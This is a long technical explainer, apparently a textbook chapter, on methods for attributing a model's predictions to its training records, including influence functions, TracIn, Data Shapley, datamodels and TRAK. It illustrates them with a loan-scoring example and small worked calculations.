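*H* is the Hessian, a square table of the loss's second derivatives. The entry in row *j* and column *k* is the rate at which the slope for parameter *j* changes as parameter *k* moves, so the three-weight loan model has nine entries. Together, the entries describe how sharply the loss curves. The more sharply it curves, the less the parameters have to move to balance the slopes again after a record is removed. Multiplying by the inverse, *H*⁻¹, converts the push that the record was exerting into how far the parameters move.

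For the loan model, the gradient on a past loan is (*p* − *y*) times its features *x*, as before. Deleting the loan changes the applicant's sum by about (1/*n*) (*p* − *y*) *x*ₐᵀ*H*⁻¹*x*, where *x*ₐ is the applicant's features. The change is larger if the model predicts the loan badly, and if the loan's features overlap with hers in a direction that the other loans constrain only weakly.

Plain similarity leaves out both factors. Koh and Liang trained a model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and found that many training images of a 7 made it less confident about a test image of a 7. When they left *H*⁻¹ out of the formula, every 7 in the training data appeared to help.

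### A worked example with four numbers

The simplest model fits a single number θ to the values 1, 2, 3 and 10, with half the squared error, ½(θ − *z*)², as the loss. The best fit is the mean, which is 4. Removing the 10 lowers the mean to 2, so the leave-one-out effect of that record on θ is −2.

The loss on the value 10 has a slope of 4 − 10 = −6. Each value's loss has a second derivative of 1, so the Hessian of the average is also 1. The formula gives (1/4) × 1 × (−6) = −1.5, which has the right sign but is a quarter too small in magnitude.

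Suppose we care about the model's loss on a test value of 2. The loss is ½(4 − 2)² = 2 with all four values and 0 without the 10, so removing the 10 lowers it by 2. The slope of the test loss at θ = 4 is 2, so the formula predicts a change of 2 × (−1.5) = −3. A fall of 3 is impossible, because the loss was only 2 and cannot be negative.

The predicted move is too small because the formula uses the Hessian of all four values. Removing the 10 also removes a quarter of the curvature, and dividing −1.5 by the remaining 3/4 gives exactly −2. The predicted fall in the loss is too large because the formula treats the slope as constant at 2, although it decreases to zero as θ reaches 2.

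Both errors shrink with more data because removing one record then barely moves the parameter, so neither the lost curvature nor the bend in the loss makes much difference. For a mean, the true change is (θ̂ − *z*)/(*n* − 1) and the formula gives (θ̂ − *z*)/*n*. If each of the four values appears a hundred times, removing one 10 moves the mean by −0.01504, and the formula gives −0.01500. The test loss falls by 0.02996, and the formula predicts 0.03000.

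### Scoring every record at once

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is far too large to invert. Koh and Liang avoid inverting it by first computing the product *H*⁻¹∇*f*. This product depends on the applicant but not on the record being scored, so they compute it once and then multiply it by each record's gradient.

They compute that product using a series. For an ordinary number *H* between 0 and 2, 1/*H* = 1 + (1 − *H*) + (1 − *H*)² + …, so for *H* = 0.5 the sum 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … approaches 2. The same series works for a suitably scaled Hessian. To add each term, they only need to multiply the Hessian by a list of numbers, which takes about as much computation as a gradient, and they can use one randomly chosen record instead of the whole dataset at each step.

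To check the estimates, Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits and chose a test image that it misclassified. For each of the 500 training images with the largest influence scores, they retrained the model without that image. The actual changes in the test loss closely matched the estimates.

They also used the scores to find bad data. They trained a model on the records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital. The data included 24 children, three of whom had been readmitted. They removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, so that three of the remaining four had been, and the model then misjudged many children in the test set. They could not identify the cause from the model's weights, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. But when they computed scores for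 one misjudged child, the four children in the training data had scores 30 to 40 times as large as those of the next most influential patients.

### When there is no single best fit

The derivation assumes that the loss has one minimum, that the loss curves upwards in every direction from that minimum, and that training has reached it. A logistic regression with a mild penalty on large weights meets these conditions, but neural networks generally do not.

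The formula fails if the model's output in the example is *a* + *b* instead of θ. Any values of *a* and *b* that add up to 4 fit equally well, so raising *a* and lowering *b* by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The curvature in that direction is zero, so the Hessian has no inverse and the formula would require dividing by zero. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) notes that large networks have many directions of zero or nearly zero curvature.

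The usual repair is damping, which adds a small number λ to each diagonal entry of the Hessian. With λ = 0.01, the formula for *a* + *b* gives a total change of −1.49, split equally between the two parameters. Damping has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters, so heavy damping shrinks every estimate. With λ = 1, the original one-parameter example gives −0.75 instead of −1.5. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) says that λ is hard to choose because there is rarely a true answer to tune it against, and that too small a value can make the scores much less accurate.

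Curvature can also be negative if training stops early. Suppose a model's output is θ², its target is 4, and training stops at θ = 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the second derivative there is −2, and dividing by it would give the influence the wrong sign. The Gauss-Newton approximation keeps the curvature that comes from the loss and drops the part that comes from the curvature of the model's output. It gives 4 in this example, is never negative for the common loss functions, and always has an inverse when damping is added.

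Koh and Liang tested a damped formula on an image network that had not finished training. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86, but the network had only 2,616 parameters, and they measured the actual changes by continuing from the existing parameters without each record instead of training from scratch. Later studies of larger networks often found that the predictions agreed little with the results of retraining.

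### What the formula estimates in a neural network

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the gap between influence scores and retraining into five parts:

- Retraining from scratch may end at a different minimum from the one nearest the trained parameters.
- Damping holds the parameters close to where they were.
- A network that had not finished training keeps improving when somebody trains it further, with or without the deleted record.
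- The formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
- The software computes the product with the inverse Hessian only approximately.

They measured these five parts of the gap on tasks ranging from predicting concrete strength to language modelling. All five were small for logistic regression. For neural networks, the first three accounted for most of the gap, and these arise because influence functions estimate a different quantity, not because the calculation is inaccurate.

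Bae and colleagues wrote that question down as the proximal Bregman response function. Its value is the set of parameters θ that minimises

(1/*n*) Σ *D*(*oᵢ*(θ), *oᵢ*(θˢ)) − ε*L*(*z*, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

where θˢ are the parameters at which training stopped, *oᵢ*(θ) is the model's output on record *i*, and ε is 1/*n* for a deleted record. *D* is a Bregman divergence, a measure of how far two outputs differ that depends on the loss. For half the squared error, it is half the squared difference. The first term keeps the predictions on all training records as they were, the second rewards a higher loss on the deleted record, and the third discourages large changes in the parameters. In other words, it asks how the existing network would change if it had to forget one record while disturbing everything else as little as possible.

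For the four numbers, this function without damping gives 2, the same as retraining. In neural networks, the function and retraining give different results. The table shows how Bae and colleagues' influence scores correlated with three versions of the true change in test loss for networks trained on handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training without the record | Proximal Bregman response |
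|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

They deleted only 20 random records per network, so the retraining figures are rough, and the last column's result for LeNet is weaker when the comparison uses ranks (0.52). But the difference between the columns is too large and regular to be an accident. Later work has adopted this reading. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that the original formula performs poorly in practice and presents the proximal Bregman version as the remedy. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped Gauss-Newton formula as the exact influence for this other function. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applies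 the same formula to language models, which a later section covers.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not "fragile", as earlier critics had said, but accurate answers to a different question. They argue that finding mislabelled or unusually influential records does not require the exact effect of retraining. In an unfinished network, retraining even adds a distraction, because much of the change comes from the extra training. This is convincing for a lender who is looking for bad records. It is less helpful to an applicant who wants to know whether she would have got the loan if the lender had never used certain records, because that question is about a model trained from scratch. (The answer may also vary from one training run to the next, a problem for a later section. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes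 averaging the scores over several runs.)

### The same odd records on every list

Another problem with using influence scores as explanations is that a few loans the model predicted badly can top the lists for many applicants who have little in common. A loan's score is proportional to the model's error on it, *p* − *y*, so a loan that was repaid despite a predicted default risk of 0.95 counts nineteen times as much as an otherwise identical loan that defaulted.

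In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) used influence functions to find the training image that most supported the model's prediction for each of 10,000 test images of digits. They found only 2,704 different training images, and the model gave the labels of these images an average probability of just 0.168. Many were badly written or mislabelled digits.

Their correction limits how much the model as a whole may change. For a fixed small change in the parameters, it asks which record one should reweight to affect this particular output most. A record that moves the parameters a long way can only have its weight changed slightly, so the calculation divides its influence by the size of that move:

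relative influence = influence / ‖*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ̂)‖

Suppose an unusual loan moves the parameters by 10 units, mostly in directions that do not affect the applicant, and has an influence of 3 on her score. A more typical loan moves them by 2 units and has an influence of 1.8. Ordinary influence ranks the unusual loan first. Relative influence divides each loan's influence by the distance it moves the parameters, which gives 0.3 for the unusual loan and 0.9 for the typical one. A second version of RelatIF divides by the square root of the record's influence on its own loss, which limits the change in the model's predictions instead of its parameters.

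With the first version of RelatIF, 8,582 different training images ranked first for the 10,000 test digits, with an average probability of 0.929. Barshan and colleagues then deleted the top image for each of 100 test digits and retrained. Deleting the images that RelatIF chose changed the test loss by 0.0084 on average, compared with 0.0106 for ordinary influence, but moved the parameters only about a tenth as far. For a network that predicts the language of a surname, ordinary influence explained the classification of "Vasyukov" as Russian with names such as Bakai and Jugai, Russian names that the network misclassified as Japanese. RelatIF returned Gasyukov, Tsayukov and other names ending in "kov".

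The second list is easier to accept but not necessarily more faithful. In a logistic model, the error *p* − *y* appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels except for its sign. A loan that barely affected the model can therefore rank first because its small effect was in the right direction. Barshan and colleagues say that a data scientist with doubtful records may want to see both lists, and they left the question of which serves people better to a user study.

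### Why single scores do not add up

The 400 badly kept loans from the first section would be hard to find with ordinary influence scores. In those records, everyone with a missed payment defaulted, as the model predicts, so its error on them is small and so is their influence. Deng and colleagues list this as a known weakness of influence functions, which give low scores to records that the model predicts confidently. Deleting just one of the 400 also changes little, because the model can still learn the same false rule from the other 399, even though the 400 together account for most of the weight on missed payments.

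The lender could add up the 400 scores, but the total would probably underestimate the effect of removing all the records together. For example, the numbers 1, 2, 3, 10, 10 and 10 have a mean of 6. Removing all three 10s lowers the mean to 2, a change of −4. The influence formula gives −0.67 for each 10, or −2 in total. Exact retraining after each single removal would also give too small a total, because removing one 10 changes the mean by −0.8, and three times that is −2.4. Each 10 removed leaves fewer values in the mean, so removing the next one changes it more.

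Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested summed influence scores on logistic regression with five datasets. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups of related records, containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data, and retrained the model without each group. The sums usually underestimated the size of the effects, often by a lot, but they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. When Koh and colleagues grouped sentence pairs by the crowdworker who had written them, the correlation was still 0.77 to 0.86. The number of examples a worker had contributed did not predict that worker's influence.

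No theorem guarantees such good rankings. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data on which the summed score had the opposite sign to a much more accurate estimate. Finding the most influential group is even harder. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) describes groups whose joint effect is larger than the sum of their single effects, so a ranking of single records can leave out a member of the most influential group. Two records can also partly cancel each other, so that their joint effect is smaller than the sum. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) proposes removing the top record, refitting the model and scoring the rest again, which solves some of these cases. But this search never puts a removed record back, so it cannot find the most influential group if the first record it removes is not in that group.

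### Rescaled influence functions

The more accurate estimate that Koh and colleagues used for comparison, called a Newton step, replaces the full Hessian with the Hessian of the remaining records. For the six numbers, removing the three 10s leaves half the curvature, so the estimate is −2 divided by 1/2, or −4, which is exactly right. The drawback is that each group of removed records needs its own inverse Hessian.

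In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) take a separate Newton step for each record and add up the results. For models such as logistic regression, this takes little computation because it only multiplies each influence score by 1/(1 − *h*), where *h* is the record's leverage, roughly its share of the curvature in its own direction. In the example with four numbers, the 10 has a leverage of 1/4, so the correction changes its score from −1.5 to −1.5 × 4/3 = −2.

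Without a penalty on the weights, the leverages of all records add up to the number of weights. With three weights and ten thousand loans, the average leverage is 0.0003 and the correction is negligible. With 5,000 weights, the average leverage is 0.5, and removing a loan with that leverage has twice the effect that the ordinary formula gives. If most records need a similar correction, ordinary scores are too small but still in the right order, which also helps to explain the results of Koh and colleagues.

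Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% of the records from five datasets of images, emails and sounds, then retrained the models. The rescaled scores were close to the true effects in nearly every case, while ordinary scores were usually too small. For a model that separates cats from dogs, ordinary scores ranked the groups of removed records in the wrong order. The rescaled scores were also closer than ordinary scores to the true effect of a planted error, such as a photograph of a car labelled "truck".

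But they still add up the effects of removing each record alone. For the three 10s they give −2.4 instead of −4, because all three values pull in the same direction. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect this to matter less in models with many parameters, where different records tend to pull in different directions. For linear regression on random data, they show that the sum stays close to the Newton step as long as the number of removed records is well below *n*/√*d*, where *d* is the number of parameters. With ten thousand loans and 5,000 weights, *n*/√*d* is about 140. Their experiments cover only logistic regression, and the method still needs an inverse Hessian, which can only be approximated for very large models. Their later paper, *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025), derives tighter error bounds for both the ordinary formula and the Newton step,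 which explain when the Newton step is markedly better.

The 400 bad loans exceed that limit, and because they share one recording error, they shift the model in the same direction, much as the three 10s do. A lender who suspects a problem like this could add up the scores for each source of loans, pick the source with the largest total relative to its size, and retrain the model once without it. Retraining takes an hour and directly measures the group's effect, at least for that training run.

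## Other scores for training records: training steps, sampled retraining and similarity

A lender with only the finished model has to estimate the effect of removing a loan, as influence functions do. If the lender saved copies of the model during training, it can check how each loan changed the model. If it can train the model thousands of times, it can compare the results from different samples of the loans. It can also look up which past loans the model treats as similar to the applicant's. Each method gives every past loan a score, but the scores measure different things, and a loan near the top of one ranking can be near the bottom of another.

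### TracIn: adding up the training steps

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, each using particular records. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposed TracIn, a method that scores records by tracking these steps. In the ideal version, each step uses one record. After the step, the analyst measures how far the loss has fallen on the case she wants to explain, and credits the fall to that record. The scores of all records then add up to the total fall in that loss over training. Integrated gradients have the same completeness property for features, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes TracIn as integrated gradients for training records.

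Nobody could keep this account in practice. The analyst would have to know the case before training began, and the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that training on one record at a time would be far too slow. TracIn therefore makes two approximations. A step moves the parameters against the record's gradient, so the loss on the case falls by about the step size times the product of the two gradients. On handwritten digits, this estimate had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss. The other approximation is to compute the product only at a few checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

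TracIn(*z*, *z*′) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇*L*(*z*, θₖ) · ∇*L*(*z*′, θₖ)

Here *z* is the training record, *z*′ is the case, θₖ are the parameters at checkpoint *k* and ηₖ is the step size. Suppose the lender saved two checkpoints, the step size was 0.1, and the product of the two gradients is 4 at the first checkpoint and 1 at the second. The loan's score is 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.5. Garima and colleagues call records with positive scores proponents, because they lowered the loss on the case, and records with negative scores opponents. (Nobody knows yet whether the applicant will default, so the lender would use the gradient of her predicted risk instead of her loss.)

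Opponents can show which categories a model might confuse. For example, a classifier of Wikipedia articles correctly labelled the article on Manuel Azaña, a Spanish prime minister, as "office-holder". The strongest opponents included articles labelled "artist" about a Polish poet who was also a politician and an American pop singer who had gone into politics.

TracIn should be better than influence functions at finding the 400 badly kept loans. Influence functions score these loans low because the finished model predicts them confidently. Its error on a default with a predicted risk of 0.95 is only 0.05. Before training, when all weights were zero, the model gave every loan a risk of 0.50, so its error on the same default was 0.50, ten times as large. An early checkpoint lets TracIn count the larger effect that the loan had on the weights at that stage. Near-copies also cause less trouble,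 because TracIn credits each copy for the training steps that used it, even if removing that copy alone would change nothing.

However, a record can help during training even if the model would be better without it. In the earlier example, a model fitted one number θ to the values 1, 2, 3 and 10, and removing the 10 lowered the loss on a test value of 2. Suppose training moved θ from 0 to 4 and the lender saved a checkpoint at each of those two values. At θ = 0, both the 10 and the test value pull θ upwards, and the product of their gradients is (−10) × (−2) = 20. At θ = 4, they pull in opposite directions, and the product is (−6) × 2 = −12. With a step size of 0.1, these products give the 10 a score of 0.8, so it counts as a proponent. If the lender had saved another checkpoint at θ = 4, the score would be −0.4.

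The choice of checkpoints therefore matters a great deal. Garima and colleagues recommend choosing them from periods when the loss is falling steadily, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* says that using only a few may reduce accuracy. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that TracIn, like influence functions, gives too much weight to outliers with very large gradients. Garima and colleagues removed misclassified records from their lists for text and photographs because the same ones kept appearing for different cases.

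Their main test was finding wrong labels. They changed the labels of 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and ranked each image by its influence on its own loss. The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, while the first 20% for influence functions and for representer points, another method discussed below, contained less than half. All three methods used only the network's last layer. The result supports using TracIn to clean data, but it gives little evidence on whether TracIn picks the right records for one applicant.

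### Data Shapley: averaging over subsets of the data

Shapley values can divide credit among training records as well as features. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, used them to work out how much to pay people for their data. The payoff *V*(*S*) is the performance of a model trained on the records in *S*, such as its accuracy on held-out cases. A record's value is the average change in *V* when that record is added to the ones before it, taken over every possible order of the records.

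Ghorbani and Zou justify the formula with three conditions. A record that never changes performance gets a value of zero, two records that always contribute equally get equal values, and if performance is a sum over test cases, each record's value is the sum of its values for those cases. The last condition lets an analyst compute a record's value for one applicant instead of the whole test set.

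Leave-one-out effects understate the value of interchangeable records. Suppose a model is 50% accurate without either of two identical loan records and 80% accurate with one or both. Removing just one leaves accuracy at 80%, so each record has a leave-one-out effect of zero. Data Shapley splits the 30-point gain equally, giving each record 15 percentage points.

The players can also be whole sources of data. Suppose the payoff is the applicant's predicted risk, and the two sources are the lender's own 9,600 loans and the 400 from the other lender. An untrained model predicts a risk of 0.50. Training on the lender's own loans gives 0.55, training on the 400 alone gives 0.90, and training on everything gives 0.80. The 400 therefore add 0.25 if they come second and 0.40 if they come first, for an average contribution of 0.325. The average contribution of the lender's own loans is −0.025.

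Removing the 400 records would lower her risk by only 0.25. The Shapley value, 0.325, is higher because it gives half its weight to a model trained on those 400 alone, which no lender would use. An applicant who asks how the records affected her score probably wants the 0.25, while someone dividing payment among data suppliers has a reason to prefer the Shapley value.

With ten thousand separate loans, the exact calculation would require a training run for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ subsets. Ghorbani and Zou instead sample random orders of the records. For each order, they add one record at a time, retrain after each addition, and stop once performance is close to that of the full model, because later records would contribute almost nothing. A single order may still require thousands of training runs. With five sources there are only 31 non-empty subsets, and the lender could train a model on each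 in little more than a day.

Ghorbani and Zou used Data Shapley to score 22 UK health centres as sources of data in a colon cancer study of 3,180 patients. The Nottingham centre received a clearly negative value, meaning that its data made predictions worse on average. Age was the strongest predictor of colon cancer in the data as a whole, but the diagnosed and healthy patients from Nottingham did not differ significantly in age. Ghorbani and Zou suspected that this explained the negative value. They also searched for mislabelled records in three datasets. Data Shapley found them after fewer inspections than leave-one-out scores, which were no better than random inspection for two of the three models.

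A record's value also depends on the other records in the dataset, so a loan's value changes whenever the lender collects more loans. *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) calls this a fundamental limitation and studies a version of the value that averages over datasets the lender might have drawn from the same population.

### Datamodels: predicting the result of retraining

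Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, treated the training process itself as something to predict. They trained many networks, each on a random half of the data, and recorded the output of each network for one case. They then fitted a linear model that predicts this output from which records were present:

predicted output = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ · [record *i* was present]

The weight θᵢ is the score of record *i*. If two loans have weights of 0.01 and 0.02 for the applicant's risk, removing both should lower her risk by 0.03. The method needs no gradients, and the same pool of trained networks can be used for every case. Most weights should be close to zero, so the regression penalises large ones. A datamodel fitted on 300,000 networks without the penalty predicted worse than one fitted on 10,000 networks with the penalty.

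Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. Each took 17 seconds, so a machine with eight fast graphics processors needed about a week. They predicted each network's margin, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. For new random halves, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margin of networks retrained on those halves. This accuracy is surprising for a simple sum, given how complicated neural network training is.

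They then removed chosen images instead of random ones. For each of 300 test images, they used the datamodels to find a small group of training images whose removal would make the network misclassify it. Removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images was enough for about half of the test images, and removing fewer than 40 was enough for a fifth. Retraining without these groups confirmed the predicted error in more than 90% of cases. When influence functions, TracIn or similarity guided the search, even the best of them had to remove more than 600 images to cause errors on a fifth of the test images. Datamodels also predicted the effects of removing groups of 10 to 1,280 images, with a correlation of 0.96 between predicted and actual effects.

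The 400 badly kept loans would be a harder case. A random half of the lender's data contains about 200 of them and almost never fewer than 170, which may be enough for the model to learn the false rule every time. If so, the datamodel would be fitted only to results from models that had learned the rule, and its prediction for removing all 400 loans would be an extrapolation. Ilyas and colleagues say that datamodels are not guaranteed to predict well for such untypical subsets, and that the subset size used for fitting affects which kinds of removal a datamodel predicts best.

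A datamodel also describes the training procedure rather than one particular model. It predicts the average output of the networks the lender might have trained, and the network that scored the applicant may differ from that average. This helps an auditor who wants to know whether the lender's data lead to bad decisions in general. Datamodels require too much computation for most lenders. If each training run took an hour, 300,000 runs would take 34 years on one machine.

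### TRAK and what its compression loses

*TRAK* (2023) introduced a much cheaper method, which Deng and colleagues class as a variant of influence functions. It has three main steps:

1. Near its trained parameters, a network behaves roughly like a linear model whose features are the slopes of its output. TRAK replaces the network with this linear model.
2. A network with a million parameters has a million slopes per record. TRAK multiplies them by a random matrix to compress them into a much shorter list, φ, which roughly preserves the products between records.
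3. It applies a formula for the leave-one-out effect in a linear model. In the simplified version, the score is the model's error on the record times φₐᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ, where φₐ belongs to the applicant, φᵢ to the past loan, and Φ contains the lists for all loans.

The matrix ΦᵀΦ replaces the Hessian. If the compressed list has 1,000 entries, the matrix has a million instead of a trillion. TRAK also averages scores over several trained networks to reduce the effects of random variation in training, and shrinks small scores towards zero.

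*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analysed the error from each step by comparing the scores with true leave-one-out effects. It considered two extremes: a test case identical to a training record, where that record's influence is strong, and a test case unrelated to the training data, where every influence is weak. The formula in the third step added hardly any error. The linear approximation added an error as large as the influence, so the size of a TRAK score is not a reliable estimate of the effect of removing a record. In a simulation with 200 parameters, the approximation inflated typical strong influences by 60% to 80%. The exact ranking of records was also unreliable. But strong influences stayed well above weak ones, which is nearly enough for an analyst who only wants to find the most influential records.

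Too much compression can destroy this gap between strong and weak influences. If the compressed list keeps a fraction *k*/*d* of the original length, strong influences shrink to about *k*/*d* of their size, but weak ones only to about √(*k*/*d*). At a fraction of 1/100, a strong influence falls to 1/100 of its size and a weak one to 1/10, so a strong influence that was five times as large as a weak one ends up half the size of the weak one. In the simulation, Tong and colleagues divided the 5th percentile of the strong influences by the 95th percentile of the weak ones, so a ratio above 1 means the two groups are almost separate.

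| Scores | Ratio |
|---|---|
| True leave-one-out effects | 1.66 |
| Linear approximation, no compression | 1.49 |
| Compressed to half the length | 1.11 |
| Compressed to a quarter | 0.89 |
| Compressed to a tenth | 0.42 |

Their proofs cover only models with fewer parameters than training records, which excludes most modern networks, but experiments on CIFAR-10 gave similar results. An analyst can guard against the problem by repeating the calculation with a longer list and checking whether the same records stay at the top.

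### Representer points: splitting the output into shares

*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a method for writing a model's output as a sum with one term per training record. The method relies on a penalty on large weights. When training has finished, the slope of the penalty balances the slopes from the records, so the weights are a sum of contributions from the records.

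Suppose a model predicts *w* times *x*, and training minimises the sum of half the squared errors plus ½*w*². The two training records have *x* = 1 and *x* = 2, and both have an outcome of 2. At the best weight, the slope of the penalty, which is *w*, equals the sum of each record's error times its *x*. This gives *w* = 1. The first record then has an error of 2 − 1 = 1 and contributes 1 × 1 = 1, while the second has no error and contributes nothing. For a new case with *x* = 3, the model predicts 3, all of which is attributed to the first record.

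In a network, the representation replaces *x*. This is the list of numbers that the last hidden layer computes for a case. A record's share is then αᵢ (*fᵢ* · *f*ₐ), where *fᵢ* and *f*ₐ are the representations of the record and the applicant. The factor αᵢ is −1/(2λ*n*) times the slope of the record's loss with respect to its output, where λ is the strength of the penalty and *n* is the number of records. Past loans get large shares if they resemble the applicant in the last hidden layer and the model still predicts them badly.

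A record's share differs from the effect of removing it. Without the first record in the example, the weight would be 0.8 and the output 2.4. The first record has a share of 3, but removing it lowers the output by only 0.6, because the second record would then raise the weight.

Most networks were not trained with the penalty that the method requires on the last layer, so the analyst has to retrain that layer. Garima and colleagues object that this produces a different model, so the shares may not be faithful to the original one. The method also ignores any effect the records had on the earlier layers. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes it as more numerically stable than influence functions, and reports that the two methods found wrong labels equally well.

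### Why similar records need not be causes

The simplest method measures similarity, without computing gradients or shares. The analyst runs the finished model on every past loan, records each loan's representation, and lists those closest to the applicant's. These nearest neighbours are the past borrowers the model treats as most like the applicant. The list may be useful to a loan officer, for example if it shows that the model groups the applicant with people whose circumstances were plainly different from hers.

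But similarity does not show that a loan affected her score. If somebody changed the outcome in one past borrower's file from "defaulted" to "repaid", leaving the finished model alone, the distance between him and the applicant would stay the same. In training, that change would reverse the direction in which his record pushed the weights. The analyst could even compute her distance to people who applied this morning. One of them might be her nearest neighbour, although the model never trained on his data. (The TracIn formula also returns a number for such a person. Garima and colleagues interpret it as the influence he would have had if training had used his record at each checkpoint.)

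Influential loans can also be very different from the applicant's. The high earner in the first section who missed six payments, for example, would probably not appear among the applicant's neighbours. The removal experiments by Ilyas and colleagues show the same problem, since similarity was one of the methods that required removing far more images than datamodels did to change a prediction.

In some cases, though, the nearest neighbours are the cause. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) stamped a small black-and-white pattern on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave each the label of the next class, so that a stamped cat was labelled "deer". The network learned to misclassify stamped test images in the same way. For each misclassified image, 50 training images were responsible. The 50 training images most similar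 to it in the last hidden layer included 98.5% of them. The top 50 from influence functions included 5.8%, and the top 50 from TRAK included 0.9%, no more than a random choice would. Presumably the pattern dominated the network's representation of every stamped image, so the training images that caused an error were also the most similar to the test image.

The researchers could recognise the right answer only because they had planted it. A lender who finds that an applicant's neighbours all came from one source has reason to suspect that source, and can check by retraining the model without its records.

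### How much information the records supplied

Tailor and colleagues ran that experiment to test a new score based on uncertainty. The score of a group of records is the increase in uncertainty about the model's output if those records are missing. A trained network gives one definite output, so they first replace it with a statistical model built from the same slopes that TRAK uses. This replacement gives each output a variance as well as a value. The score is then

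information loss = ½ ln(variance without the group / variance with it)

and its unit is the nat. Suppose two past loans have exactly the applicant's features. The variance is 1 without either loan, 1/2 with one and 1/3 with both. Removing one of them loses ½ ln 1.5 = 0.20 nats, and removing both loses ½ ln 3 = 0.55, which is more than twice as much. Adding up influence scores for single records would miss this, because each loan makes the other partly redundant.

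The variance depends on the features of the past loans but not on whether the borrowers repaid. This keeps outliers and wrong labels from dominating the list, but the score cannot show whether a loan raised or lowered the applicant's predicted risk. She could learn that the model's information about people like her comes mainly from the 400 badly kept loan records, but not that those records had harmed her.

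Finding the group with the largest loss is impractical because there are too many groups to check. Tailor and colleagues therefore also propose measuring how much uncertainty would fall if the model trained only on the group. They build the group one record at a time, each time adding the record that most reduces the uncertainty left by those already chosen, so a near-copy of a chosen record ranks low. A theorem guarantees that a group chosen this way achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction. The method needs only the final model and one pass over the data.

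In the stamped-image experiment, information loss found essentially all of the responsible images. In a second test, Tailor and colleagues removed the records that each method chose, retrained, and counted how many correct predictions became wrong. Their methods did best on two image datasets, with TRAK close behind on CIFAR-10. On a language task, influence functions did better when few records were removed. The researchers let each method remove only records with the same label as the test case, which they say may have magnified the differences. This restriction probably favoured their own scores, which ignore labels.

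### Which part of a training record mattered

An applicant who sees an influential past loan still doesn't know what the model learned from it. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, address this problem for images by combining attribution to training data with attribution to inputs. They first score a training image by how closely the direction of its gradient matches that of the test image's gradient. They then treat that score as the output to explain, and compute how it would change with each pixel of the training image. This produces a saliency map of the training image instead of the test image.

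They tested it on a network that distinguishes sheep from cows. Every training image of a sheep had a red square in the corner, and the network learned to rely on the square. It then often classified sheep without a square as cows. When applied to one of these test images, GradCAM highlighted the sheep. It could not highlight the missing square, whose absence explained the error. The new method picked out training images of sheep and highlighted their red squares.

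In a linear model, the calculation can be exact. Suppose the true outcome is the sum of two features, and the second feature is zero in every training record except one. In that record, the first feature is 0, the second is 2, and the outcome is 2. If the model is trained to minimize half the sum of squared errors plus a penalty of ½*w*² on each weight, it learns a weight of 0.8 for the second feature. For a new case where the first feature is 0 and the second is 1, the output is 0.8, all of which comes from the second feature of that one record. For the lender, the corresponding answer would be the missed-payments column in the 400 loans.

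Large networks have no such exact answer, so Bacha and George ran an experiment on CIFAR-10. They took images that the network had not trained on, kept only some of the pixels in each, and trained the network for one more step on these reduced images. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average when they kept the top-scoring 20% of pixels, but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20%. The advantage shrank as they kept more pixels and was no longer statistically clear at 70%. This confirms that the highlighted pixels matter for the next training step, but it does not show that a network trained from scratch without them would have given a different answer.

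### What each method needs and answers

Credit-scoring models often consist of decision trees, which have no gradients for TracIn or TRAK to use. Data Shapley and datamodels still work, because they only require retraining. For neural networks, the choice of method depends on what the lender has kept and what it wants to know.

| Method | Needs | Cost | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Checkpoints from training | One gradient per record and checkpoint | Did training steps that used this record help or hurt on this case? |
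| Data Shapley | Many retrainings | Up to one training run per record for each sampled order | What does this record add on average, over all orders of adding data? |
| Datamodels | Many retrainings | 300,000 training runs for CIFAR-10, then one regression per case | How would the average output change without these records? |
| TRAK | Final model, preferably from several training runs | One compressed gradient per record and model | Which records would change the output most by their absence? |
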